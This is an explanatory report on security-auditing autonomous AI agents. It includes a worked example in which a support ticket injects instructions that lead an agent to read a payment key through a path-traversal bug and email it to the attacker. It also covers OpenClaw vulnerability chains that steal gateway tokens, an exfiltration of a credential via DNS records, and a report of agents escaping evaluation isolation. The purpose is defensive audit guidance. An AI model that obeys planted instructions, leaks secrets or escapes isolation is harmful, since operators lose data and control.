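# Security auditing of autonomous AI agents: how tools, permissions and context combine into attack chains

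## What an agent system is made of and what a security audit of it asks

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. At each step the model chooses a tool call, such as reading a file or sending a message, receives the result, and continues until the task is done. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and move data between systems, and give them the logins, tokens or standing permissions this work requires. A security audit of an agent examines who can influence how the agent uses that access. This is often hard to determine because agents read a lot of text written by strangers, such as emails, web pages and bug reports, and the model may follow an instruction in that text as though its user had typed it.

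### One tool call from request to effect

The model only produces text. Everything around it is the harness, the ordinary software that assembles the model's input, dispatches its tool calls and applies approvals and limits. Engineers often write agent = model + harness, and *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, starts from the same definition. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) uses a stricter one, under which software is a harness only if, while the task is running, it supplies a loop, an interface to tools, management of what the model reads, and control mechanisms such as limits and verification. Auditors will also meet the term "evaluation harness", which this definition excludes because that software scores a model's work after the task has run.

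A tool is any function the agent can call. The context is everything the model receives as input at a given step: instructions, conversation history, retrieved documents, earlier tool results and stored memory.

Suppose an accounts employee asks an agent, "Have we paid the invoice the printing firm sent this morning? Let them know." The agent has three tools, one each for searching the mailbox, looking up payments and sending mail.

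The harness acts first. It puts the employee's sentence into a longer document, together with the operator's standing instructions and a description of each tool. (OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the same step in the company's coding agent.) The model reads that document and produces a short piece of structured text:

```json
{"name": "search_mail", "arguments": {"sender": "printing firm", "date": "today"}}
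```

Nothing has happened outside the model yet. The harness parses the text, finds the tool with that name and applies its rules, which may include asking the employee to approve. People tend to confuse two kinds of rule, sandboxes and permissions, although either can fail while the other holds. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) distinguishes a sandbox, which sets the boundary that the system enforces on the agent's actions, from permissions, which determine which actions inside that boundary the agent may take without asking.

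If the call passes, the harness sends it on. Many agents now do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for connecting agents to external tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*), and by July 2026 the Model Context Protocol project (2026) counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits. The harness asks an MCP server for a list of the tools it offers, then adds each tool's name, plain-language description and input schema to the context. The model doesn't connect to the server directly, so when it picks a tool, the harness sends the server a `tools/call` message with the tool's name and the arguments.

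The harness then attaches an authorisation token to the request. The server checks the token and queries the mail service with a credential that covers this mailbox. The email comes back and the harness appends it to the context. The model reads it, proposes a payments lookup, reads the result, and then proposes `send_mail` with a recipient and a text. The harness dispatches the call, and the mail service finds the credential valid and sends the message outside the company. Real tasks can be much longer. OpenAI notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

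In *Tools* (2026), the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification requires servers to validate inputs and implement access controls, but only recommends that a human be able to deny tool calls. So an auditor can't infer from a system's use of MCP that a human approves its tool calls.

### Why text in the context can steer the agent

A chatbot only displays the model's output, but an agent's harness executes part of it, so anything that changes the output can change what the agent does. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) class the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output must be validated before it is run. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that a trick that draws forbidden text out of a chatbot can become a command to read, write, send or execute in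 a connected agent.

An outsider can influence that output without talking to the agent, by placing instructions in material the agent reads while doing someone else's task. This is called indirect prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in which a recruiter uses a model to score CVs and a candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him. In the accounts department, anyone who can send mail to the right address can write part of what the model reads.

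Older software had a similar problem, and good fixes exist for it. A database engine that receives a parameterised query treats the user's input as data, whatever it contains, and an operating system can mark a region of memory as non-executable. Both fixes work because the machine already handles instructions and data differently. A language model has no such distinction. It receives the operator's policy, the employee's request and the stranger's email as a single stream of tokens (the word fragments a model processes) and predicts the next one. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) interprets much of the research on prompt injection as an attempt to build non-executable memory for language models, and no solution has been widely adopted.

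Better labels would not fully solve the problem, because the same sentence can be data in one task and an instruction in another. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of an email that is content to report when the user has asked for an inbox summary, but a directive to share project details in a different context. Designers also cannot have the agent ignore every instruction it finds while working, because people use agents for jobs like following the setup steps in a repository.

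Model developers try to train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the operator's system message outranks the user and the user outranks tool results. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested how 14 open-weight models handle conflicts between these sources. It used 1,080 scenarios in which up to five sources gave incompatible instructions, and varied only how those instructions were delivered. In one trial, the operator, a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a saved note each specified a different naming style for the same data fields, and Qwen3-8B used the style from the tool result.

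The position of conflicting lines strongly affected which one a model followed. When both lines were in one message, models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either, depending on the model. When the lines were in separate messages, the range was only 23% to 63%. Every Qwen model followed later lines over an operator's line at the start of the context in most conflicts, whereas OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly followed the operator when they acted at all. By the researchers' keyword count, at most 2.92% of replies flagged or hedged the conflict. The conflicts were harmless, no attacker had refined the wording, and the sample did not include the largest commercial models, so the figures don't estimate how often a real attack succeeds. They are decent evidence that a message's role is a weak cue to the model and does not work as an access control.

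It is not known whether training can fix this. Researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities conjecture in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. David C sees "a good chance" that prompt injection will never be properly mitigated in the way that parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection. Neither claim is proven, and models may well get harder to fool. For an audit, it is enough that models sometimes confuse instructions with data and that nobody can list in advance the inputs that will cause this.

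### Borrowed authority and the confused deputy

Unlike the stranger who writes to the accounts department, the agent can open the payments database. It acts on delegated authority, the power that a person or system lends it through credentials, their scopes and any standing approvals. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, describes the agent as a non-human identity, with permissions but no independent intent. The usual mechanisms for delegating authority, such as OAuth tokens, determine at the time of issue whether a client may act for a user on a resource. They don't determine which combinations of permitted actions are acceptable, or take account of what the agent has already done. A token that lets the agent send the reply to the printing firm will normally let it send other messages as well.

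This kind of problem is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of a compiler there could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had a licence to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics, and the company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's licence. The company lost the billing data.

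The compiler's code was correct when it was written. Hardy argued that it became wrong when the staff added the licence, because it then held authority from two sources, the user and the system, and could not specify which one a given write should use. Checking file names would not have helped much, because some users might have had a legitimate reason to write into that directory, and the billing file was not the only sensitive one in it. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, then found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A user would pass the compiler a capability for the debugging file, but could not pass one for the billing file without holding it.

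A confused deputy is a program that someone induces to use its own authority on behalf of a person who lacks that authority. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) document *Security Best Practices* uses the term more narrowly, for a flaw in how proxy servers handle consent. Hardy's distinction between naming a thing and having a right to it also applies to agent systems. An MCP server may give the model an identifier for, say, a shopping basket, which the model passes back on later calls. Under MCP's guidance, such an identifier is a name and not a capability, so a server that authenticates its callers should check on every call that the caller is authorised to use it.

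Agents are harder to fix than the compiler. The compiler received a file name where it expected one, but an agent's model can also mistake a stranger's text for an instruction, which is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises designers to assume that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. This shifts the focus from how the model interprets text to what it can access. Muruaga argues that an attacker can induce an agent to leak documents if it has an external communication tool, but not if it lacks one, whatever text enters its context. This is true as long as no other tool can send data out, which takes work to verify.

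### The question an audit answers

A security audit of an agent tests whether someone can use the agent to cause an effect they have no authority to cause. For the accounts department, the audit could test whether a person who can only send email to the department's address can get the agent to email them another supplier's payment record.

Under the definition in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a forbidden call that the model proposes is not a security violation if the harness blocks it before execution. An agent can also make a forbidden call and still give a good final answer, so the answer alone may not reveal the violation. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) therefore uses logs of the whole run and evidence from the backend services, and checks them against rules about who may use which tool and what information may flow where.

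"Someone" is usually an outsider or a user with few privileges, but it should include the agent itself. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations used shared infrastructure to escape their isolation and compromised systems at both companies. A missing check at the point of action is an audit finding whether the bad call came from a planted email or the model's own error.

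Several other exercises look similar and answer different questions.

| Exercise | Question it answers | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model safety test | Will the model produce harmful or forbidden output if someone asks for it or tricks it? | What the harness would execute, and with whose credentials |
| Penetration test | Can a skilled tester break in, within an agreed time and set of targets? | Routes the tester did not try |
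| Benchmark | How does this system score on a fixed set of tasks, next to other systems? | The tools, data and permissions of this particular deployment |
| Compliance review | Does the organisation have the controls that a named standard or law requires? | Whether those controls stop a particular misuse |

Model safety tests are probably the easiest to mistake for an audit, because both may involve someone trying to manipulate a model. In a typical jailbreak test the user is the adversary, whereas in an indirect injection the user is more often the victim and has made a legitimate request. In practice, different kinds of assessment overlap. A penetration tester who plants a document for the agent to read is doing part of an auditor's job, and an auditor will use benchmark results to decide where to look first. Buyers should check which of these questions a supplier's "audit" answered before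 relying on it.

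## How a software bug becomes an unauthorised action

An attack chain is a sequence of steps that ends in an unauthorised effect, though each step may be permitted or minor on its own. One of the steps is often an ordinary software bug that nobody considered urgent. The support agent described next is hypothetical, but its parts are all common.

### An invented support agent

Suppose a software company runs an agent on its support desk. Anyone can open a ticket through a form on the company's website. The agent reads the ticket, looks up whatever it needs and replies by email. It has six tools:

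| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | Returns the text of a support ticket |
| `search_customers` | Looks up customer records |
| `fetch_url` | Retrieves a web page |
| `run_report` | Opens a saved report and returns its contents |
| `send_email` | Sends a message from the support address |
| `remember` | Stores a note that later runs load into the context |

Before the agent existed, three trusted employees used `run_report` to open sales reports by typing the name of a file in the reports folder. The code never checks that the file is in that folder, so typing a path to a file elsewhere on the server opens that file. Programmers call this bug path traversal. A reviewer could reasonably have called it minor at the time, because all three employees could already log in to the server and read the same files.

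Then the company connected `run_report` to the agent. Nobody changed the code, but anyone who can fill in a web form can now influence an input that only three people used to control.

An outsider opens a ticket about a failed export. The ticket also contains an instruction to consult a "report", which is really a configuration file holding the key to the company's payment service. The agent calls `read_ticket`, and the text enters the context. The model follows the instruction and proposes a `run_report` call with that file's path. The harness confirms that the agent may use `run_report` and dispatches the call, and the file's contents enter the context. The model then includes those contents in a reply to the ticket's author and proposes a `send_email` call to send it. Replying to ticket authors is the agent's job, so the harness dispatches this call too, and the outsider receives the key.

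Auditors describe such a chain by its sources, its sinks and the trust boundaries between them. A source is a point where untrusted data enters, and a sink is an operation that does harm if that data controls it. A trust boundary is a point where data or a request passes from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. Secrets can leak across it in the other direction, as the key does here.

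| Step | What crossed which boundary | Missing check |
|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | A stranger's text went from a public form into the context | No reliable one exists, since the agent has to read tickets |
| `run_report` | A file path the stranger had influenced went from the model to the company's file system | Is this file in the reports folder? |
| `send_email` | The contents of a secret file went from the company's server to an outsider | May this person have this data? |

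### Where the chain breaks

The bug came from the tool. The permissions made it useful to an outsider because the account that runs `run_report` can read the key file, and the agent has standing approval to call both `run_report` and `send_email`. The context supplied the stranger's instruction and also connected the two tools, which share no code. The key got from one to the other only because the model read the output of `run_report` and wrote the input to `send_email`.

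The simplest fix is to make `run_report` reject any file outside the reports folder. That breaks the chain at its second step even if the ticket has misled the model. The company could instead run the tool under an account that can't read the key file, but this protects only the key, not the other files the account can read.

Removing `send_email` alone may not stop the leak. The agent could also send the key out through `fetch_url` by putting it in the web address it requests, which the receiving server sees. It could use `remember` to store the key until a later run that has a way to send it. To stop the leak by removing tools, the company would have to close all of these routes.

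Allowing the agent to write only to the ticket's author would not stop this attack, because the attacker is the ticket's author. Human approval of each email helps only if the approver reads the whole message and recognises a key in it, which is a lot to expect of someone approving two hundred replies a day. A filter for suspicious tickets would make each attempt less likely to succeed, but the attacker can open more than one ticket and needs only one success.

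### The OpenClaw advisories

OpenClaw is an open-source agent framework that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps such as Telegram and Slack. It can run shell commands, edit files and control a browser. Its developers released it in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot, and it became very popular in January 2026. Security researchers then publicly examined it, producing an unusually large record of how an agent's software fails.

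Most of that record consists of advisories, which are published notices of vulnerabilities. Some vulnerabilities also have a CVE, a number in the public catalogue. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) covers the 470 advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. It classifies them by attack surface, meaning the interface at which an attacker can interact with the system.

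| Attack surface | What it covers | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway WebSocket interface | Logins, roles and requests at the central server | 121 | 25.7% |
| Channel input interface | Messages arriving from 15 messaging platforms | 119 | 25.3% |
| Exec policy engine | Rules on which shell commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch interface | The step from a proposed call to a running tool | 69 | 14.7% |
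| Container boundary | The sandbox around tools | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugin and skill distribution | Add-ons that third parties write | 28 | 6.0% |
| Agent context window | Everything the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host OS interface | The user's shell, files and network | 3 | 0.6% |
| LLM provider interface | The connection to the model | 2 | 0.4% |
| Inter-agent communication | Messages between agents | 1 | 0.2% |

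The gateway has seven Critical and 47 High advisories, more than any other surface, partly because everything else goes through it. It authenticates the messaging adapters, passes requests to the agent, and relays commands to the "node host", the process that runs them on the user's machine.

These counts show where people found bugs, which is only loosely related to where attackers would get in. In an earlier snapshot of 190 advisories from February, the exec policy engine had the most, with 46, and the gateway had only 40. The total is also uncertain. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification framework for agents with a case study of OpenClaw, counts over 100 advisories from public trackers and notes that vendors reached larger totals by counting differently.

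The low number for the context window is probably the most misleading. Under OpenClaw's *trust model*, prompt injection alone does not prove an authentication bypass. A report that a stranger's message had steered the model without crossing any other boundary might therefore never have become an advisory.

Bugs like the one in `run_report` appear in published security advisories. In the February snapshot, Suwansathit and colleagues found eight path-traversal advisories among those for file and process handling. In these cases, OpenClaw checked that a file was in the permitted folder, but did so before working out where links in the path led.

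The study also divides an attack into six stages. Five come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and the researchers added the sixth, context manipulation.

1. **Initial access:** hostile content enters the system, as when the outsider's ticket arrives.
2. **Context manipulation:** that content changes what the model proposes.
3. **Execution:** the agent makes tool calls that it would not otherwise have made.
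4. **Credential access:** the attacker obtains a password, key or token.
5. **Privilege escalation:** the attacker uses the credential, or a weak rule, to gain more power.
6. **Impact:** the attacker achieves the aim, such as stealing data or running programs.

An attack need not use every stage. The support agent's chain has no privilege escalation unless the outsider goes on to use the key.

Suwansathit and colleagues argue that ordinary policy enforcement alone can't deal with context manipulation, because the policy engine receives what looks like a legitimate tool call. This is true when the rules allow the call with those exact arguments, as they do for the email to the ticket's author. But a check on the file path would refuse the `run_report` call, whatever led the model to propose it.

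### From a tool call to code on the host

The study's main example combines three flaws in the gateway and the node host. The researchers reconstructed it by comparing the code before and after each patch.

The chain starts with an unchecked gateway address. OpenClaw's messaging code normally connects to the operator's own gateway, but it would also connect to any other address that the calling code supplied. One of the agent's tools had the same weakness and took the address as a parameter of the tool call, so anyone who could steer the model could choose the server that OpenClaw contacted. According to the study, OpenClaw sends its authentication token as it opens a connection, so the owner of that server could record the token.

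With the token, the attacker logs in to the real gateway as an operator. Operators could send commands to connected machines, and two of those commands read and rewrote the list of programs that a machine would run without prompting the user. The attacker adds a program to the list, and the machine then runs it with the user's full privileges.

The software did not check that the address belonged to a gateway the operator had configured. It also did not separate the right to run commands from the right to change which commands need approval. Suwansathit and colleagues observe that each omission was reasonable in its own part of the code, as long as no one involved was malicious.

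### Whether the chain is complete and unauthenticated

The study describes this as a "complete unauthenticated remote code execution path" that starts from a model's tool call. Both adjectives are too strong.

The attacker authenticates with a stolen token, so "unauthenticated" can only mean that the attacker starts without a credential. Whether even that is true depends on how the attacker triggers the tool call. A path that begins at the tool call leaves out initial access and context manipulation, the first two of the study's six stages. GitHub's *GHSA-g6q9-8fvw-f7rf* (2026), the advisory for the address flaw, limits the risk to those who can trigger such calls directly or indirectly. In typical setups these are authenticated operators and trusted automation, and the advisory calls the flaw "not a drive-by issue for arbitrary internet users" unless a deployment lets untrusted users trigger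 the calls. An outsider whose messages the agent reads could plausibly trigger them through prompt injection, but the study reports no test of this.

According to the same advisory, the flaw usually causes a failed outbound connection and, in some settings, allows limited probing of the network. The advisory doesn't mention a stolen token. The researchers may have seen something its writer missed, and running the affected version and inspecting what it sends would settle the question.

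A stolen token is also useless to an attacker who can't reach the gateway. Attackers could reach many gateways over the internet. *ASTELD* repeats an estimate of about 500,000 internet-facing OpenClaw installations. But if a gateway accepts only connections from its own machine, the attacker needs another way in.

According to its gateway documentation, OpenClaw also requires approval for each new device, a step called pairing, unless local auto-approval is on. *CVE-2026-28472* (2026) describes a flaw that let attackers skip the device check before version 2026.2.2. The address flaw in the agent's tool lasted until version 2026.2.14. In the releases between those two versions, a token alone may not have been enough.

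The study's citations don't settle any of this. The study refers to three advisories of Moderate or High severity but cites only two for the chain. Both describe other flaws, so an auditor who followed them to reproduce the chain would test something else. GitHub's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026) concerns OpenClaw's browser control page, which took a gateway address from a link and sent the stored token there as soon as the page loaded. GitHub's *GHSA-GV46-4XFQ-JV58* (2026) concerns a different way around approvals, in which a logged-in client could mark its own command as approved. That advisory is rated Critical, above the study's stated range.

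The two advisories make the later part of the chain more believable. In the control-page attack, which doesn't involve a model, the victim clicks one link, the token leaks, and the attacker can change the gateway's settings and run code. This works even when the gateway accepts only local connections, because the victim's own browser makes the connection. According to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, researchers had demonstrated the attack, but there was no confirmed widespread exploitation at the time.

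There is good evidence that someone with a token and a route to the gateway could run code on the host, but the claim that a model's tool call would hand over the token rests on a reading of the source code. Auditors call such a claim a candidate finding. It becomes a validated finding when someone demonstrates the violation in the running agent.

### Why single fixes leave chains open

Either patch alone would have broken this chain. If OpenClaw rejects the attacker's address, the token stays where it is, and if the gateway blocks changes to the approval list, the attacker can't use the token to change it. But each patch closes only one route to a dangerous operation, and there may be others. The address check doesn't protect against someone who finds the token in a log file, and even with the approval patch, someone who steals the token can still do everything else an operator is allowed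 to do.

For example, OpenClaw's handling of gateway addresses needed fixes in three places. The developers added a check to the browser's control page in version 2026.1.29, but the agent's tool still accepted any address until they restricted it in 2026.2.14. GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026) then described another route, through the code that forwards message actions, which could still send gateway credentials to an address the model had supplied. Version 2026.5.2 fixed that flaw, which was much narrower because it covered only addresses on the same machine. All three flaws arose from essentially the same failure to check that the address belonged to the operator's gateway.

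A call site is a place where code calls a function. If each call site has its own check, every check has to be correct, and anyone who adds a call site has to know that it needs one. If the check is inside the function that opens the connection, every caller goes through it, including any added later.

OpenClaw operators can list the people who may instruct the agent, and each messaging adapter checked senders against that list in its own way. In the February snapshot, 13 advisories concern adapters that matched senders by a name that users can change. On Nextcloud Talk, if the operator had listed the user ID "alice", anyone who changed their display name to "alice" could instruct the agent. The Telegram adapter had an automated test confirming that matching by username worked, so the flaw made that test pass. Suwansathit and colleagues think one shared function for identifying senders would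 have prevented all 13.

Software can also check permissions correctly on one route to an action but not on another. OpenClaw can hold a shell command until someone approves it, and a direct request to approve one requires a specific permission. GitLab's *GHSA-mqpw-46fh-299h* (2026) describes how a client without that permission could send the approval as a chat command. The chat code passed the request on through an internal client with higher privileges, and the gateway accepted it. The chat code was a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's story. GitHub's *GHSA-MQPW-46FH-299H* (2026), a fuller version of the same notice, adds that the flaw matters mainly where several clients have different permissions, and less where one person runs everything.

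Most advisories describe one flaw at a time, which makes such connections hard to spot. GitLab's *GHSA-943q-mwmv-hhvh* (2026) is a partial exception, covering two OpenClaw issues that could combine. The gateway let logged-in callers use tools for creating and controlling agent sessions, and some clients could automatically approve requests for risky tools. According to the notice, the two issues together could do considerably more damage in exposed or badly configured installations.

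Suwansathit and colleagues recommend a single policy boundary between the layers. Every request would carry a record of who started it, such as the operator, the agent or another session, and one piece of code would decide whether that party may make that request with those parameters. Some of OpenClaw's fixes follow this approach in part. After GHSA-GV46, the gateway removes any approval mark that a client supplies and restores one only if it matches a recorded approval for the same request and device. In version 2026.4.23, the developers replaced a list of settings the agent may not change with a short list of settings it may change. Under the old list, the agent could change any new setting until someone added it to the list. GitHub's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* justifies this change by stating that the model "is not a trusted principal" in OpenClaw's security model.

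With a single boundary, a mistake there affects the whole system. The boundary also has to identify who really started a request, which is hard once a stranger's text and the user's words have mixed in the agent's context. Even a perfect boundary will approve a series of requests that are harmful only together if it checks each one separately.

### A chain with no bug

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on controlling agents' tool calls, gives an example of such a series. An agent doing routine maintenance follows a runbook, a written list of steps. The runbook tells it to read a "deployment check" value from a local file and put it in a DNS record. DNS is the internet's public directory of domain names, and maintenance jobs often involve updating it. The value is actually the server's API credential, so whoever controls the domain can get the credential by reading the record.

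Both tools work as their developers intended, and the agent is allowed to read the file and to update DNS records. There is no faulty line of code to patch, and a scanner that looks for known vulnerabilities would find nothing wrong with either tool. But nothing checks whether a value from this file may be sent to this destination. Zhang and colleagues point out that permission to read a value does not include permission to send it somewhere.

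They also tried a harmless version, in which a runbook asks the agent to read a value from a file and place it in a domain name. The value was synthetic, and the DNS tool only recorded what it would have done. The agent copied the value into the DNS request on both platforms, DeepSeek Harness and OpenCode. They ran the test once on each, with no monitoring in place, so it shows that the chain can happen but not how often. They modelled the test on a real vulnerability, CVE-2025-55284, so the public catalogue does include at least one case with the same flow of data. Whether such a chain counts as a bug depends partly on whether someone can identify a product that should have stopped it.

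Without a bug to fix, the company has to change the permissions or the flow of data. It could keep the credential where the agent can't read it, or allow DNS changes only for domains the company controls. It could also block values from protected files in outgoing requests, though a check for exact copies will miss a value the agent has rewritten.

In another OpenClaw case, the agent's permissions hardly matter. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a malicious skill, an add-on made of instructions for the agent, published under the name of a stock-price service. OpenClaw loaded skill instructions into the context with the same standing as the operator's own. This skill's instructions directed the user to install an extra program, which was malware. According to the study's abstract, the skill runs the malware "entirely within the LLM context", but in the step-by-step account the user runs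 it on the agent's advice. Rules about which commands the agent may run don't apply, because the agent only has to display text to someone who trusts it.

The support agent is also vulnerable to an attack chain that requires no bug. Even if the company repairs `run_report`, an outsider can still open a ticket that leads the agent to look up another customer with `search_customers` and include the record in its reply. The support desk can't operate without both tools, so the company can't simply remove one. It needs a check that the record belongs to the person who will receive the email. Neither tool can currently make that check, because `search_customers` receives no information about who will read its results, and `send_email` receives none about where its text came from.

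## Setting the scope of the audit

If the company that runs the support agent hires an auditor, it will probably ask for something like "check that the agent is secure". That is too vague to test, so the auditor first writes a scope that lists the parts of the system, what needs protecting, who might attack it and which events would count as a violation. The company should sign the scope before the first test, partly because it also records which systems the auditor may touch.

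### Listing the parts

The tools are usually easy to list, because the harness already describes them to the model. The inventory should also include:

- each model the harness calls, with its version, including any second model that filters input or summarises old messages
- each MCP server, and who runs it
- each credential, with its scopes, its expiry date and the tools that use it
- each memory store or document index, and who can write to it
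- each scheduled job that starts the agent without a person's request
- each other agent that sends this one work or reads its output
- each connection that users added themselves

The account that `run_report` runs under matters more than the tool's name. Saul (2026), who manages a customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to catalogue execution roles, API keys, service accounts, delegation tokens and chains of trust between services before an incident.

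Connections that users added themselves are the hardest to find. *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how people share their logins with agents, or run agents on their own machines under their own accounts, and leave keys in configuration files and logs. Such an agent looks like its user in most records, so the IT department may not know it exists. An auditor can look for it in the list of outside apps that staff have authorised in their mail and file accounts, and in MCP configuration files on developers' machines.

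The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six national cyber agencies, recommends keeping a registry of agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and denying access to any unlisted agent or key. If the company has such a registry, the auditor can repeat the comparison. If not, the auditor's inventory may be the company's first complete list of its agents.

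Any inventory goes out of date. Some agents create sub-agents or load new packages while they work, and the operator of an MCP server can change a tool after the audit. The auditor should therefore date the inventory and keep a copy of every tool description.

### Naming the assets and the attackers

Dehghantanha and Homayoun's survey lists four kinds of asset: sensitive data, credentials, the underlying infrastructure and the integrity of the agent's behaviour. It also covers whether a reviewer could trust the logs after an attack. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang add "agency control", which means that the agent can't exceed its user's intent, its tools' privileges or the organisation's policy. These categories help an auditor notice omissions, but the scope has to name specific assets, such as "the key to the payment service", so that a tester knows what to look for.

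The scope should describe each attacker by what they can do at the start. An outsider who can only place content, such as a web page, an email or a ticket, may never use the agent.

A user can exceed their own authority by openly asking the agent to do something they aren't allowed to do themselves. The six agencies give the example of an agent that installs software patches. A staff member outside the IT group asks it to install a patch and delete the firewall logs, and it does both because its own permissions allow it.

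A malicious tool supplier controls a tool's description and everything the tool returns. A compromised honest supplier belongs in the same row, because the attacker gains the same control. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker compromises a low-risk tool connected to a procurement agent and can then use the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments.

If one agent fully trusts requests from another, anyone who can steer the second agent can use those requests to steer the first.

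Attackers can move between these positions. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe an attacker who starts as an ordinary user, plants text on a public page and gains further access when the agent retrieves it. The scope should still keep the positions separate, because attacks from each one test different checks. For example, a rule about who may instruct the agent could stop the unauthorised user but do nothing about a result returned by a supplier's tool.

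Both surveys also include insiders who can change the agent's settings or read its secrets. An auditor can reasonably exclude an administrator who could do the same damage without the agent, as long as the auditor records the exclusion in the scope. The scope should also have a row with no attacker, for harm the agent causes by its own error.

### Deciding what will count as a violation

A violation condition specifies an observable event and the log or service that would show it. "The agent is manipulated" is a poor condition because two people could read the same transcript and disagree about whether it was met. "The mail server sends customer A's record to someone other than customer A" is much better. The condition has to include the recipient because the support agent routinely and legitimately sends customers their own records.

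Agents do many odd things, and after a week of testing, auditors may be tempted to call one of them a finding or to explain it away. Both are harder if the auditors wrote down what counts as a finding before testing began.

For leaks, the auditor can plant a unique fake value, called a canary, in every protected file and record. If the value from the key file turns up in an outgoing email, the auditor knows where it came from. The agent may reword or encode a value, so someone should also read a sample of the messages. For unauthorised actions, the condition is a change in a system, such as a new payment, a deleted log or a cloud bill above an agreed sum.

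The scope should also specify how to record attempts that a guardrail stops, because these attempts show how far the attacker got. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes a similar category, the "near-miss", from guidance that three US agencies published in October 2026.

That guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), also defines an "SI control incident", but too narrowly for an auditor to copy unchanged. The term covers significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise its operator's controls. SI stands for "super intelligence", the name for AI that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use. "Uninstructed" excludes anything an adversary directed, so the National Law Review reads the definition as leaving out actions that prompt injection caused. The definition suits the document's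 main readers, who train and evaluate very capable agents and worry about what those agents do unprompted. A company that used it as its only violation condition would miss the whole attack on the support agent.

### Using OWASP and ATLAS to find gaps

Once the auditor has a draft, they can check it against public lists of known risks to find what is missing. OWASP, a non-profit best known for its list of common web application flaws, released a list for agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces the ten entries, and Auth0, a company that sells login software, defines several of them in plain language. The right-hand column applies them to the support agent.

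| Entry | What it covers | In the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Planted instructions change what the agent tries to do | A ticket redirects the agent |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool to do harm | `run_report` opens a secret file |
| ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | Credentials let the agent act beyond its intended scope | The account behind `run_report` can read the payment key |
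| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Someone poisons a component that the agent loads | A supplier changes a tool |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent runs a command that gives an attacker control | No tool is meant to run code, which the code review should confirm |
| ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | Planted data affects later decisions | `remember` stores a stranger's claim |
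| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An attacker forges or intercepts messages between agents | Not applicable without a second agent |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads and grows across connected agents | Not applicable without a second agent |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A persuasive agent leads a person to do something unsafe | An employee approves a bad reply because the agent explains it well |
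| ASI10 Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its intended scope or pursues hidden goals | The agent looks up records that no ticket requires |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues call these ten risks "lived experience", but their announcement names examples for only six, leaving out ASI03, ASI07, ASI08 and ASI09. Those four may still be important, but an auditor can't infer from the list that all ten are equally common.

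MITRE ATLAS, from the organisation behind ATT&CK, is a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques attackers use against AI systems. It helps an auditor work out the steps of an attack and describe them in terms other security teams recognise. An auditor who has written "the attacker plants a note in memory", for example, can look up what attackers do next. One listed technique is a prompt that copies itself, which can carry planted instructions from one session to the next.

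The six agencies recommend both OWASP's work and ATLAS for threat modelling, but warn that existing frameworks may not fully capture attacks unique to agents. In that warning, they name ATLAS and OWASP's older list for language model applications. They mention OWASP's newer list for agents only in their further reading, so an auditor can't infer much about it from the warning.

Neither OWASP nor MITRE can know which data flows a particular company permits, so the table doesn't include rules such as keeping customer A's record from customer B. The leak of the payment key also falls under at least three entries, so an auditor who tests the entries one at a time could record three modest problems and miss the chain that connects them. Ordinary bugs such as path traversal need a separate code review, and the STRIDE-based categories in a later section are better suited to that. It's best to write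 the company's own violation conditions first, then go through both lists and note where each entry applies or why it doesn't.

### What official guidance asks of operators

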